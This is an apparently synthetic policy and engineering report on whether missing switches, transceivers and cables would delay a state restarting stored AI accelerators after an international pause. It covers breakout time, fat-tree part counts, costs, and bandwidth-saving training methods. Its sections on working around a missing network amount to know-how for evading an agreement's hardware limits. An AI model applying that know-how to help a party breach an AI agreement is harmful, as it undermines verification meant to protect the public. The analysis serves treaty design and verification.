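# Networking equipment as a limit on restarting stored AI accelerators

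## What does it take to bring stored accelerators back into use?

An AI accelerator is a chip for the arithmetic of machine learning; the best known are Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Companies train the most capable AI systems in data centres that hold many thousands of them. Several researchers have proposed international agreements to halt or slow this training, and any such agreement has to deal with the accelerators that already exist. The parties could destroy the surplus or put it into sealed storage, which means switching the equipment off and monitoring it with seals, cameras or inspectors, so that the other parties would notice if a state removed any of it.

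A state that later decides to resume large training runs would need both its stored accelerators and the networking equipment that joins thousands of them into one machine: switches, cables, network cards and the small optical modules at the ends of the fibres. If it lacks this equipment, it has to obtain it, which may take time. How much time depends first on what was stored with the chips.

### Why an agreement might keep the chips

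Destroying accelerators is better than storing them if the only aim is to slow a return to training. A state with no advanced accelerators would have to make or buy them again, which is hard to do quickly or quietly. The case for storage rests mostly on the expectation that the limits will one day end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a fixed period of restraint, after which a new organisation, founded at the start of that period, would specify the conditions for relaxing it. Governments that expect to resume training have little reason to destroy expensive hardware they would then need to replace. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites market data showing that an H100, an Nvidia accelerator from 2023, costs more to rent now than it did several years ago.

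An agreement might permit accelerators to be used for inference, which means running models that have already been trained. The chips that train a model can also do this, and inference produces most of the economic value of AI. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) describes a regime in which existing models keep running in monitored data centres. He treats powering chips off, with inspectors from rival states to confirm it, as a last resort for states that do not trust the monitoring, because it ends the income from inference. Storage would therefore probably apply to surplus chips, or to a period when monitoring is not good enough. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would let large sites keep operating under monitoring and prepare other facilities to receive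 relocated chips. The scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* includes a reserve in "cold storage".

### Breakout and breakout time

Breakout is when a state openly or secretly resumes AI development that an agreement forbids. The term comes from nuclear arms control. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included rules for surplus enrichment equipment. It aimed to keep Iran's breakout time, the time the country would need to acquire enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, at a year or more.

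People who write about AI agreements have borrowed the idea of breakout time but have not quite settled what it measures. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, defines it in one place as the time an actor would need to do particular prohibited things, and in another as the time to success once efforts start in earnest. Only the second definition includes a starting point, which matters if a state can prepare for months before doing anything forbidden. The agenda lists secret chip production and covert data centres as cases that need estimates. It suggests dismantling the supply chain for computing hardware as one way to lengthen breakout time, but leaves open how long it should be.

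A September 2026 proposal for an AI pause, written quickly ahead of that month's summit between Trump and Xi, uses the Iran deal as its model. Negotiators would first define a gravely dangerous capability, such as an AI that improves itself without human help or one that enables a biological attack. They would then estimate the breakout time, which is how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to reach that capability from whatever the agreement still allows, and tighten the limits until it is at least two to three years. Limits on models and limits on chips can partly substitute for each other. For example, a pause that permits a weaker model and twice as many accelerators might give about the same breakout time as one with a stronger model and half the accelerators.

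The author chose the two-to-three-year figure by judgement rather than calculation. The author reasons that AI progress speeds itself up and is hard to predict, so a breakout time that looks like three years could really be one, and that slow institutions need about a year to react. The author admits that the one-year minimum is somewhat arbitrary. It seems a reasonable margin, but it isn't a finding about how fast a state could move.

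That clock also runs until the state has a dangerous system, so it includes training and any research the state still has to do. For networking equipment, it is more useful to stop the clock earlier, on the day a training cluster of a stated size is running. (The Iranian clock also stopped early, when the uranium was ready rather than when there was a usable weapon.) On this measure, a shortage of switches that delays a state by four months adds four months of breakout time, but that is only a small part of a target of two or three years.

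### Why training needs a network

According to Barnett, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs. A single accelerator would need thousands of years to do the same work, and its memory could not hold the model. Engineers therefore split the work across many accelerators, which need a network to connect them.

In each step of training, the accelerators process different pieces of the training data and calculate how the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, should change. They must then combine these results, so that every copy of the model receives the same update, before the next step can begin. A long run can have a hundred thousand steps or more, and in an ordinary run a single slow network link delays all the accelerators.

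As a rough example, the proposed changes to a model with 100 billion parameters take up 200 gigabytes per training step, at two bytes per parameter. If the eight accelerators in each server share one copy of the model, each handles 25 gigabytes. The usual method of combining results across many servers sends about twice that amount, 50 gigabytes, out through each accelerator's network card. This takes one second at 400 gigabits per second, and 400 seconds over an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second. Over 100,000 steps, the exchanges take a little more than a day on the fast network and about fifteen months on the office network. Engineers can reduce the delay by running part of the exchange during computation or by using methods that exchange results less often, but a warehouse of accelerators with ordinary computer networking is still a poor substitute for a training cluster.

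Any restraint that networking equipment provides applies to training, not to running a finished model. Barnett points out that a model trained on tens of thousands of GPUs can run on a cluster of only a few. Losing a data-centre network would therefore hardly affect a state that already holds a dangerous model and only wants to use it.

### The parts of the network

Accelerators in a cluster communicate over two networks. The scale-up network links the accelerators within one server or rack. Nvidia's version, NVLink, joins eight accelerators in a standard H100 server and 72 in the company's later NVL72 racks. The scale-out network connects the servers or racks across the data centre, usually using the InfiniBand or Ethernet standard. An H100 can send data to its neighbours over NVLink about nine times as fast as through a 400-gigabit network card, so engineers try to keep the heaviest traffic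 inside the server or rack. The word "fabric" covers all the equipment in both networks.

Data sent from one accelerator to another at the far end of the hall passes through several kinds of networking equipment. It leaves the server through a network card, which connects the server to the scale-out network. In a training server, each accelerator commonly has its own card. A copper cable may carry the data to the first switch, a device that forwards data among the many links plugged into it. Copper is cheap and reliable, but at these speeds it works only over a few metres. For longer links, an optical transceiver, a plug-in module about the size of a finger, turns the electrical signal into light, which travels through a glass fibre to a second transceiver that turns it back. In a large cluster, the data may go up through two or three tiers of switches and back down to reach the other accelerator.

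The scale-up network has its own switches. In an eight-accelerator H100 server, these are chips on the same board as the accelerators, so anyone who has the board has the switches. In an NVL72 rack, they sit in separate trays and connect to the accelerators through copper cables at the back.

### Which input would be the slowest?

A restart requires the accelerators and the servers that house them, including ordinary processors and memory, along with the network fabric, electric power and cooling. It also requires training software and staff who can assemble a cluster and keep it running.

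For companies building data centres in 2026, the accelerators are the last thing to arrive. CNAS found in May 2026 that chip production had become the tightest limit on the build-out, replacing power, which had most often been the limit in 2024 and 2025. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, needs two to four years or longer to build a new factory, and memory is also in short supply. The limit varies by company. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025, while OpenAI's executives said in early 2026 that their limit had moved from power to chips.

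A stockpile takes this limit away. The years that TSMC spent making the chips are already in the warehouse, and some other input becomes the slowest. Since a determined state would work on all of them at once, the delays do not add up. Roughly:

restart time ≈ the longest of the delays for servers, fabric, power, cooling, staff and software, plus the time for assembly and testing

Suppose a state needs twelve months to obtain the network fabric and nine months to get a power connection. The missing fabric then delays the restart by three months, because the state would have spent the first nine waiting for power anyway. If power takes fifteen months, the missing fabric adds no delay. A long wait for switches is therefore weak evidence that networking equipment limits the restart, unless one also knows what else the state would be waiting for.

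Electricity is the other obvious candidate for the last requirement to be met, but a state that has put its accelerators into storage has also freed the power they used. The main warnings about power concern the United States, which is adding data centres as fast as it can. *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, treats the speed at which a site can get electricity as the critical factor in data-centre investment. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) expected the American AI sector to need at least 50 gigawatts of capacity by 2028, and also warned of bottlenecks in supply chains and labour. For stored accelerators, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a MIRI report, puts the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. Power is no obstacle if the state kept that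 connection idle. If it gave the connection to another user, such as a steelworks, it would have to reclaim it, which a government can usually do faster than a company can get a new line.

Software is probably the smallest obstacle, since anyone can copy it and hide the copies. Staffing is harder to judge. People who have built a large cluster would still be around after a short halt, but after ten years many would have moved on or forgotten much of what they knew.

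The supply of networking equipment is also partly tied to the chip shortage. CNAS notes that networking chips and ordinary processors are made from the same kind of silicon wafers as the computing part of an accelerator. A state with plenty of accelerators but no switches could therefore still have to wait for scarce chips, which its stockpile was meant to prevent.

### Three forms of storage

All of this assumes that the network fabric is missing, but it may not be. "Storage" could mean at least three things, each of which would leave the state with different equipment.

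| What goes into storage | Scale-up network | Scale-out network | Power and cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole data centre, switched off in place | Complete | Complete | In place, if the site keeps its grid connection |
| Complete racks, moved to a depot | Complete inside each rack | Network cards and any switches in the rack; no links between racks | Needs a new or emptied site |
| Loose servers or boards | Only what sits on the server or board itself | Network cards with servers; usually nothing with bare boards | Needs a new or emptied site |

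Switching off a data centre in place takes the least work, and outsiders can check it without going inside. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes unplugging a site from its main and backup supply as trivial in principle, and suggests power draw or perhaps thermal imaging as evidence. This is also the weakest safeguard against breakout, because the network fabric stays cabled and the state mostly has to restore power and cooling and replace whatever has failed in the meantime. Networking equipment adds no delay unless the agreement requires its removal.

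Racks in a depot are an intermediate case, and how much of their network they lack depends on the make. An NVL72 rack keeps its 72 accelerators connected to each other. With Google's TPUs, chip-to-chip links also run between racks, partly over optical fibre, so moving the racks to a depot also breaks up the scale-up network. In both cases, the switches, transceivers and fibre that connected the racks stay in the old hall. If nobody seals or removes that equipment, the state can return the racks and reconnect them without replacing the network.

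Loose hardware is the furthest from working order. The same MIRI report notes that accelerators need server racks, cooling and networking equipment to run, so a state could show inspectors that its chips are idle by stacking them on a table. Having to replace this equipment also lengthens a restart. An H100 board without its server lacks CPUs, memory and network cards, and a tray from an NVL72 rack also lacks the switches that connected it to the other trays. The memory alone could be expensive, as CNAS reports that some prices for DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, rose by more than 600 percent in 2025. A state with bare boards may therefore have to wait for servers as well as networking equipment, and the servers could well take longer.

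## How many switches, transceivers and cables does a training cluster need?

A state that has its accelerators but not the network between them can work out most of the equipment it needs from the number of accelerators. Large clusters commonly use a fat-tree layout for the scale-out network, and short formulas give the number of switches and cables in it. The scale-up network needs a separate count because most of its parts are built into the server or rack.

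### How a fat-tree grows

A switch has a fixed number of ports, often 64 in recent InfiniBand clusters, and each port takes one link. A 64-port switch can therefore connect up to 64 accelerators. To connect more, engineers arrange switches in tiers. Each switch in the lowest tier, called a leaf, uses half its ports for accelerators and half for links to a second tier of spine switches. A leaf can then pass data up as fast as its accelerators send it, so in principle they can all transmit at full speed at once. This design is called a fat tree because its capacity does not shrink towards the top.

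Suppose a cluster has N accelerators, each with one network port, and every switch has k ports. Each leaf switch connects k/2 ports to accelerators and k/2 to spine switches, so the cluster needs 2N/k leaves, with N links from leaves to spines. Spines have no switches above them, so they can use all k ports for leaves, and N/k spines are enough. The total is 3N/k switches and 2N links, half between accelerators and leaves and half between leaves and spines.

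In a two-tier network, every leaf switch needs a link to every spine switch. A spine has only k ports, so there can be at most k leaves. With k/2 accelerators on each leaf, the network can connect at most k²/2 accelerators, or 2,048 with 64-port switches.

A larger cluster needs a third tier, the core switches. Engineers group the leaves and spines into pods, each with k/2 leaves, k/2 spines and k²/4 accelerators. The spines now split their ports between the leaves below and the core switches above, so the cluster needs twice as many spines. Each core switch has one link to each pod, so it can connect up to k pods, which sets the new limit at k³/4 accelerators.

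| | Two tiers | Three tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf switches | 2N/k | 2N/k |
| Spine switches | N/k | 2N/k |
| Core switches | none | N/k |
| All switches | 3N/k | 5N/k |
| Links | 2N | 3N |
| Largest cluster | k²/2 | k³/4 |
| Largest cluster with 64-port switches | 2,048 | 65,536 |

*An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026) gives the same three-tier limit, with k³/2 links between switches, or 2N for a full tree. Each further tier adds 2N/k switches and N links. *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One* (2024) puts a four-tier network for a very large data centre at 87,500 switches and 2.4 million links between switches. The formulas give the same numbers for 800,000 accelerators on 64-port switches.

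### The parts for 16,384 accelerators

A cluster of 16,384 accelerators is within the range that Barnett gives for training a frontier model. With 64-port switches running at 400 gigabits per second per port, a cluster of this size is too large for two tiers of switches. Three tiers need 5 × 16,384 / 64 = 1,280 switches and 3 × 16,384 = 49,152 links.

If every link is optical, each has a transceiver at both ends. There are 98,304 link ends, 16,384 at the servers and 81,920 at the switches. One transceiver commonly serves two switch ports, so the switches need 40,960 transceivers. With single-port transceivers in the servers, the total is 57,344, or 3.5 per accelerator.

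| Part | Number | Per accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf switches | 512 | 1 per 32 |
| Spine switches | 512 | 1 per 32 |
| Core switches | 256 | 1 per 64 |
| Links | 49,152 | 3 |
| Double-port modules on switches | 40,960 | 2.5 |
| Single-port modules on servers | 16,384 | 1 |

*DGX SuperPOD Architecture*, Nvidia's published plan for clusters of H100 servers, lists exactly these switches for 16,384 accelerators, with 16,384 cables at each of the three levels. The match confirms the arithmetic but little else, because Nvidia starts from the same layout.

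NVIDIA's *Major Components*, a detailed parts list, provides a better test of the module count. For a cluster of 127 servers with 1,016 accelerators, it lists 48 compute switches, 2,040 cables and 1,536 switch modules. These numbers match the two-tier formulas after allowing for a missing 128th server. But the list includes only 508 modules for the servers, because each server uses four double-port modules for its eight accelerators. Built with those servers, the 16,384-accelerator cluster would need 49,152 modules, or three per accelerator. If a state stored complete servers, the servers' modules might still be plugged into their network cards, and the state would then need only the 40,960 modules for the switches.

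Some published designs use more switches than the formula gives. For 9,216 accelerators in NVL72 racks, NVIDIA (2025) specifies 1,040 switches, whereas 5N/k gives 720. Much of the gap arises because each leaf switch connects to only 18 accelerators, one from each compute tray in a rack, although a 64-port leaf could serve 32. This makes the cabling regular but leaves many ports empty. A state in a hurry would not have to copy this layout, so the formula is a better guide to how many switches a state needs than to how many inspectors would find in an existing hall.

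The formulas also leave out the networks for storage and management. Besides its 48 compute switches, the 127-server cluster has 16 InfiniBand switches for storage and 16 Ethernet switches for management. Some of the management switches are office-grade equipment running at one gigabit per second, but the storage switches are the same model as the compute switches. The newer design in NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, for servers with the company's Rubin accelerators, also has separate storage and management networks.

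### What changes the count

The 1,280 switches are what one standard design needs. A different design can join the same 16,384 accelerators with far fewer parts:

| Design for 16,384 accelerators | Switches | Links | Optical modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three tiers, 64-port switches, all optical | 1,280 | 49,152 | 57,344 |
| The same, with copper between servers and leaves | 1,280 | 49,152 | 32,768 |
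| The same as the first, with 3:1 oversubscription at the leaves | about 600 | about 27,300 | about 35,500 |
| Three tiers, 144-port switches | about 570 | 49,152 | 57,344 |
| Eight separate two-tier networks, 64-port switches | 768 | 32,768 | 40,960 |

Using copper cables reduces the number of transceivers needed, but not the number of switches. Copper can replace optical fibre in only the lowest third of the links, those between accelerators and leaves, because the others are too long. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (nacicankaya, 2026), a study of how to monitor data-centre traffic, puts the practical reach of high-speed copper at less than three to five metres. Even the lowest links are usually longer than that in Nvidia's layout, where the first accelerator in every server connects to one leaf, the second to another, and so on. A 64-port leaf then takes one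 cable from each of 32 servers, which fill eight racks at four servers per rack. *Major Components* specifies optical fibre for the whole compute network.

A state short of transceivers could instead put one leaf switch in each rack. The four servers in a rack have 32 accelerators, which is the number a 64-port leaf can serve, and short copper cables would reach all of them. This would save 24,576 transceivers, or 43 percent of the total, but more traffic would have to go through the spine switches because accelerators in different racks would no longer share a leaf.

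*Oversubscription* means giving the upper tiers less capacity than the accelerators could use at once. At a ratio of 3:1, a 64-port leaf serves 48 accelerators and has only 16 links to the tier above. The 16,384 accelerators then need 342 leaves instead of 512, and the tiers above them shrink by two thirds. Nvidia keeps its compute networks at full capacity but accepts some oversubscription for storage, at a ratio near 4:3 in its design for B300 servers (NVIDIA, 2025). How much oversubscription a training run can tolerate depends on the model and the training method.

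*Larger switches* help most when they remove a tier. The B300 design uses switches with 144 ports at 800 gigabits per second, which raises the two-tier limit from 2,048 accelerators to 10,368. For 4,608 accelerators, Nvidia specifies 64 leaves and 36 spines, or 100 switches. That is four more than the formula gives, because each leaf's 72 upward links divide evenly among 36 spines but not among 32. With 64-port switches, the same cluster would need three tiers, 360 switches and 50% more links.

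The parts list for this cluster has 4,608 modules for the servers and 4,608 for the links between leaves and spines. It lists 2,034 for the leaf ports that face the servers, but the cable count implies 2,304, so Nvidia seems to have swapped two digits. Using 2,304, the total is 11,520 modules, or 2.5 per accelerator, as the formulas predict for two tiers.

At 16,384 accelerators, the 144-port switch does not quite remove the third tier, but it cuts the number of switches by more than half. The number of links and modules stays the same.

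*Separate networks*, called planes, get around the size limit. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), by engineers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes eight two-tier trees side by side, one for each of the eight accelerators in a server. Each tree connects 2,048 accelerators with 96 switches, so all eight connect 16,384 accelerators with 768 switches. To reach another plane, an accelerator first passes its data over NVLink to the accelerator in the same server that is connected to that plane. DeepSeek built only a version with just over two thousand accelerators, citing policy and regulatory constraints. On 2,048 of them, its model trained at practically the same speed as on a conventional single network. That is fairly good evidence for the method, although it doesn't test the full size.

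*Multi-Plane HyperX* (Wang, 2026) describes networks with several planes as increasingly common in AI data centres. *RailX* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Alibaba joins about 15,000 accelerators at 400 gigabits per second with 360 switches, each equivalent to 128 ports at that speed. The two-tier formula gives 352 switches. This is a better check on the formula than Nvidia's plans, because it concerns another company's network. Using two planes of 144-port switches would join the 16,384 accelerators with about 340 switches, roughly a quarter of the 1,280.

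These counts all assume one network port per accelerator, but some clusters have fewer or more. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) describes an older DeepSeek cluster of 10,000 A100 accelerators, the generation before the H100, in which each eight-accelerator server had a single port. Its network consisted of two two-tier trees, each with 60 switches and 800 ports, for a total of about 120 switches. NVIDIA's *Network Logical Architecture* describes a design that splits each accelerator's network card into two 400-gigabit ports on separate planes. For 144 accelerators, that design needs 12 switches with 128 ports each and 576 optical modules, or four per accelerator.

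The number of switches a state needs for a given number of accelerators can therefore vary severalfold. An estimate of 1,280 switches is reasonable for a state that rebuilds a standard H100 network, but too high for one that is willing to redesign it.

### Inside a rack-scale system

Unlike an H100 board, an NVL72 rack has its scale-up switches in separate trays, so they need a separate count. According to NVIDIA, each rack has 18 compute trays with four accelerators each, and nine switch trays with two NVLink switch chips each. Every accelerator has 18 NVLink connections, one to each switch chip, so data moving between any two of the 72 accelerators passes through only one switch chip. Each accelerator's 18 connections together carry 1.8 terabytes per second.

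Each rack has 72 × 18 = 1,296 of these connections, all of them copper, so the scale-up network needs no transceivers. NVIDIA puts the number of cables at more than 5,000, or about four per connection. The cables sit in pre-assembled cartridges at the back of the rack, and the trays have blind-mate connectors that engage when someone slides the tray into place, so technicians don't have to plug in each cable.

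Joining 16,384 accelerators in this form takes 228 racks with 2,052 switch trays and well over a million copper cables, not counting the links between racks. For those links, each compute tray has four network cards, one per accelerator, and the fat-tree formulas apply as before.

A state that has kept only the compute trays would also need NVLink switch trays and cable cartridges, which may be hard to buy separately. Nvidia lists its InfiniBand switches as components with their own model number, but treats the NVLink trays and cartridges as part of the rack. A customer normally gets them by buying a rack, along with 72 more accelerators. Nvidia presumably supplies them as spares for repairs, so it may be possible to obtain them alone, but a large order for spares without racks would be conspicuous. The switches between racks are easier to replace because they follow common standards. Cisco,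 for instance, publishes a design that joins NVL72 racks with its own Ethernet switches.

If an agreement stored the switch trays and cartridges separately from the compute trays, a state with only the compute trays could therefore not easily replace the missing parts with a different design. It could still use the compute trays' network cards to connect them as 18 small servers per rack, but it would lose the fast data exchange among 72 accelerators and have to plan its training runs around that.

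### Google's and Huawei's designs

Google's larger TPU systems do not use a fat-tree for the links between chips. Feng and colleagues describe the network of TPU v4, an older generation. The chips form cubes with four chips along each edge, and each chip connects directly to its neighbours. Links from the faces of a cube go to optical circuit switches, which use tiny mirrors to steer light from one fibre into another. An optical circuit switch holds each connection in place, usually for a whole training job, and does not read and route each packet of data as a normal switch does, so it needs no transceivers of its own.

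A TPU system needs far fewer switches than a fat-tree. Each cube of 64 chips has 16 chips on each of its six faces, and so 96 outgoing links. Each optical switch takes two links from every cube, one from each of two opposite faces, so the system needs 48 switches. With 128 ports, each switch can serve 64 cubes, or 4,096 chips. A fat-tree of 64-port switches would need 320 switches for the same number of accelerators. The TPU system has 6,144 optical links, or 1.5 per chip, each with a transceiver only at the cube's end. The comparison is a little unfair to the fat-tree, which gives any two accelerators a fast path, whereas data in a TPU system may have to pass through many other chips.

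Current TPU systems are larger, with more than 9,000 chips according to nacicankaya, who considers that enough to pretrain a frontier model without links to other systems. Google also sends light in both directions through a single fibre, with a component called a circulator at each end to separate incoming from outgoing light. This halves the number of ports it needs on the optical switches, but means that standard transceivers are not a drop-in replacement. A state restarting TPUs would need fewer but more specialised parts than one restarting Nvidia accelerators.

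The same idea could reduce the number of parts needed to network Nvidia's accelerators. *Opus* (2026) proposes a scale-out network in which optical circuit switches replace all the tiers of ordinary switches, leaving one transceiver per accelerator. In its cost model, the network becomes three to four times cheaper. These are estimates for a proposed design, and a state that needed to restart quickly might prefer a design its engineers have already run.

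Huawei uses more optics than Nvidia. Its CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 accelerators into one scale-up network that spans several racks. That is too far for copper, so the system needs optical modules for links that Nvidia makes with copper cables inside an NVL72. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* cites Unified Bus, the link technology in CloudMatrix 384, as a new way to merge the scale-up and scale-out networks. An agreement that sealed optical modules would probably affect Huawei's systems more than Nvidia's, because even Huawei's scale-up network needs them to work.

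### The network's share of the cost

Feng and colleagues estimate the cost of a three-tier network for NVL72 racks. They use the same ratios as the formulas above, five switch ports and three links per accelerator, so a rack of 72 accelerators needs 360 ports and 216 links at 800 gigabits per second. They price a 64-port switch at $40,000 and an optical link with its transceivers at $2,000. The rack's share of the switches costs $225,000 and its links cost $432,000, for a total of $657,000. This adds 21.9 percent to the price of a $3 million rack, so the scale-out network makes up about 18 percent of the combined cost.

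About two thirds of this money goes on the optical links and a third on the switches. The link price looks plausible, since *Opus* gives a price of $879 for an 800-gigabit transceiver, or $1,758 for the pair that a link needs.

The authors also attribute about 30 percent of the rack's price to the scale-up network. They get this by subtracting the $2.16 million price of 36 separate processor modules from the price of the rack. This is probably too high, because the difference also pays for power supplies, cooling and the rack itself. If the whole difference went on NVLink, the two networks together would come to about 41 percent of the total, so that figure is best read as an upper limit.

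Other figures for the scale-out network are in the same range. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* puts a three-tier network at $7,500 per accelerator and DeepSeek's eight-plane design at $4,390. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the hardware of xAI's Colossus cost $7 billion for 200,000 accelerators, or $35,000 each. If the $35,000 covers the whole system, a three-tier network at $7,500 would be about a fifth of it. The network's share is smaller when the total includes the building, power and cooling. nacicankaya assumes that hardware makes up two thirds of a data centre's cost, so a network that is 18 percent of the hardware cost would be 12 percent of the total. *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One* gives 10 percent as a common budget for networking, though a standard fat-tree for the very large data centre in that paper would cost much more.

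At these prices, a complete scale-out network for 16,384 accelerators costs roughly $70 million to $150 million. The rest of the hardware would cost more than $500 million at Colossus's price per accelerator. A government that can afford the accelerators can also afford a second network, and could buy it before breaking the agreement. If it has not, the price is unlikely to delay it for long, and the length of the delay will depend on how quickly manufacturers can deliver the parts.

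## How much of the network can a training run do without?

A missing switch or transceiver delays a restart only if the training run needs it. Standard layouts let every accelerator send to every other at full speed, but training traffic is much less evenly spread. Most of it stays inside a server or rack, and engineers can reduce the rest by changing how they train. A state with only part of its network fabric may therefore be able to start anyway, though the run would be slower or the model worse.

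### What the accelerators send each other

Network traffic depends on how engineers divide the work, as *The Life of a Token* (2026) explains. The earlier example with 100 billion parameters used *data parallelism*, in which groups of accelerators with full copies of the model split the training data and combine their results after every step. *Pipeline parallelism* splits the model by layers, which are the successive stages of its calculation. One set of accelerators holds the first few layers, the next set holds the next few, and each set passes on only its final output.

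*Tensor parallelism* splits each layer among several accelerators. Each computes part of the layer's result, and they must add the parts together before any can start the next layer. *Sequence parallelism*, which divides a long text among accelerators, also makes them exchange data within layers. *Expert parallelism* is used in mixture-of-experts models, in which each token (a word or piece of a word) passes through only a few of many sub-networks called experts. The experts sit on different accelerators, so in every layer that has experts, tokens must travel to their experts and the results back.

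Liao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UB-Mesh*, break down the traffic for one of Huawei's in-house models, a mixture-of-experts model with two trillion parameters:

| Type of parallelism | Number of transfers | Size of each | Share of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | 4,992 | 360 MB | 52.9% |
| Sequence | 4,992 and 1,664 | 180 and 360 MB | 44.1% |
| Expert | 4,992 | 10.5 MB | 1.5% |
| Data | 64 | 712 MB | 1.3% |
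| Pipeline | 26 | 192 MB | 0.1% |

Tensor parallelism usually runs among 8 to 64 neighbouring accelerators, so its traffic can stay on the scale-up network. Data parallelism traffic usually has to cross the hall, but it makes up only slightly more than one percent of the traffic.

These shares come from one model and one way of dividing it. The expert share could be much higher in other models, because it grows with the number of experts each token uses. *HybridEP* (2025) says this traffic is so large and frequent that engineers run expert parallelism almost only on high-performance networks. *On the Impact of Intra-node Communication* (2025) models training with 10 or 15 percent of traffic crossing between servers, several times Huawei's figure for data and pipeline parallelism combined. In both cases, most of the data travels only a short distance.

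Huawei built its UB-Mesh network around this pattern. Short electrical cables connect neighbouring accelerators directly, and the long links have much less capacity. By Huawei's own evaluation, the design uses 98 percent fewer large switches and 93 percent fewer optical modules than a full-capacity network, and loses less than 7 percent of performance. A state could not rewire stored Nvidia servers like this, because their fast links end at Nvidia's own switch chips. But the result suggests that a standard network has far more long-distance capacity than training uses.

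### A worked example

Suppose a state wants to train a model with 400 billion parameters on 16,384 accelerators, each of which sustains 400 TFLOP/s, or 400 trillion operations per second. Each training step covers 16 million tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the time to compute one step is:

6 × (400 × 10⁹) × (16 × 10⁶) / (16,384 × 400 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 seconds

The engineers divide the accelerators into 16 groups of 1,024, and each group holds one copy of the model. At two bytes per parameter, the proposed changes take up 800 gigabytes. The accelerators in a group first combine their results among themselves, which leaves each of them responsible for 1/1,024 of the total, or 0.78 gigabytes. Each then exchanges this piece with its counterparts in the other 15 groups. With n groups, the usual ring method sends 2(n − 1)/n times the size of the piece, so each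 accelerator sends:

0.78 GB × 2 × 15/16 ≈ 1.5 GB per step

| Link between groups, per accelerator | Time for the exchange | Total step, if computing waits for it |
|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s | 0.03 s | 5.9 s |
| 10 Gb/s | 1.2 s | 7.0 s |
| 1 Gb/s | 12 s | 18 s |

A network with one fortieth of the usual capacity between groups therefore lengthens the run by about 20 percent. Engineers can often hide all of this delay by running the exchange during the computing. At 1 Gb/s they can hide only part of the delay, and the run takes two to three times as long. This is still much faster than the 400 seconds per step in the earlier example with an office connection, where each copy of the model had only eight accelerators to share the sending.

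Google already trains in a similar way. According to the web reference *multicluster training*, each of its TPU superpods holds one copy of the model, and data parallelism connects the superpods within and across data centres.

The example leaves out failures and the short delay each message adds, and it assumes that every accelerator has its own link out of the group. Its most important assumption is that each group of 1,024 accelerators keeps a fast internal network, with NVLink inside the servers and a scale-out network connecting the group's 128 servers.

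The traffic inside a group is far larger. Suppose the model has roughly 400 billion parameters, with 126 layers and 16,384 numbers representing each token. In tensor parallelism, engineers split every layer across the eight accelerators in a server. The accelerators add up their partial results four times per layer, twice on the way forward and twice on the way back. Each accelerator sends about 226 gigabytes per step to do this, 150 times as much as it sends to other groups. The transfer takes half a second over NVLink on an H100, 4.5 seconds over a 400-gigabit network card, and three minutes over a 10-gigabit link. Engineers could avoid tensor parallelism by relying more on the other methods, but they would have to fit larger pieces of the model into each accelerator's memory.

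Smaller groups need fewer switches but have to send more data to each other. Each group also needs enough memory for a full copy of the model. Common training methods use about 16 bytes per parameter, so 400 billion parameters take 6.4 terabytes, ten times what the accelerators in an eight-H100 server can hold. An NVL72 rack has more than 13 terabytes, which is enough. If each rack were a group, there would be 228 groups, and each accelerator would send 22 gigabytes per step to other racks. This would take 0.4 seconds at 400 Gb/s but 18 seconds at 10 Gb/s, three times as long as the computing. A state with complete racks and only ordinary networking between them would therefore have to make the racks communicate less often.

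### Training with less communication

Groups do not have to exchange results after every step. In the DiLoCo method, which DeepMind introduced in 2023, each group trains alone for a number of steps and then sends the total change in its copy of the model's parameters. A second optimiser uses the average of these changes to update the shared model. The early tests used small models, with at most 400 million parameters in DeepMind's original work and 10 billion in the INTELLECT-1 project in 2024.

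Infrequent exchange alone isn't enough when a whole site shares one slow link. *DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) considers a 100-billion-parameter model trained at three sites with 1 Gb/s between them. If the sites exchange results after every 500 one-second steps, they compute for about eight minutes and then wait for more than an hour. The paper's method therefore also compresses the data and runs the next round of training during the exchange.

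The paper tests this method on a 107-billion-parameter model, using 160 A800 accelerators and a 1 Gb/s limit on data-parallel traffic. It processed 3,728 tokens per second, against 10.4 for ordinary training over the same links. That 357-fold speed-up is not a very useful measure, because the ordinary training was too slow to be practical. If the throughput is for the whole cluster, each accelerator did about 15 TFLOP/s of useful work, roughly a twentieth of an A800's peak. The paper calls the loss of quality negligible, which seems generous. After 4,000 steps the training loss, a measure of prediction error, was 4.20, against 3.90 for ordinary training. A variant without compression reached 4.02, at less than a third of the speed.

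*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, which Google DeepMind published in April 2026, gives stronger evidence on quality. The team split the accelerators into eight groups and the model into 24 fragments. The groups exchanged one fragment at each step, so they exchanged the whole model every 24 steps, and they kept computing while the data traveled. At 9 billion parameters, the model averaged 68.0 on text benchmarks, against 67.8 with ordinary training, and 55.3 on image benchmarks, against 56.2. These differences are probably noise.

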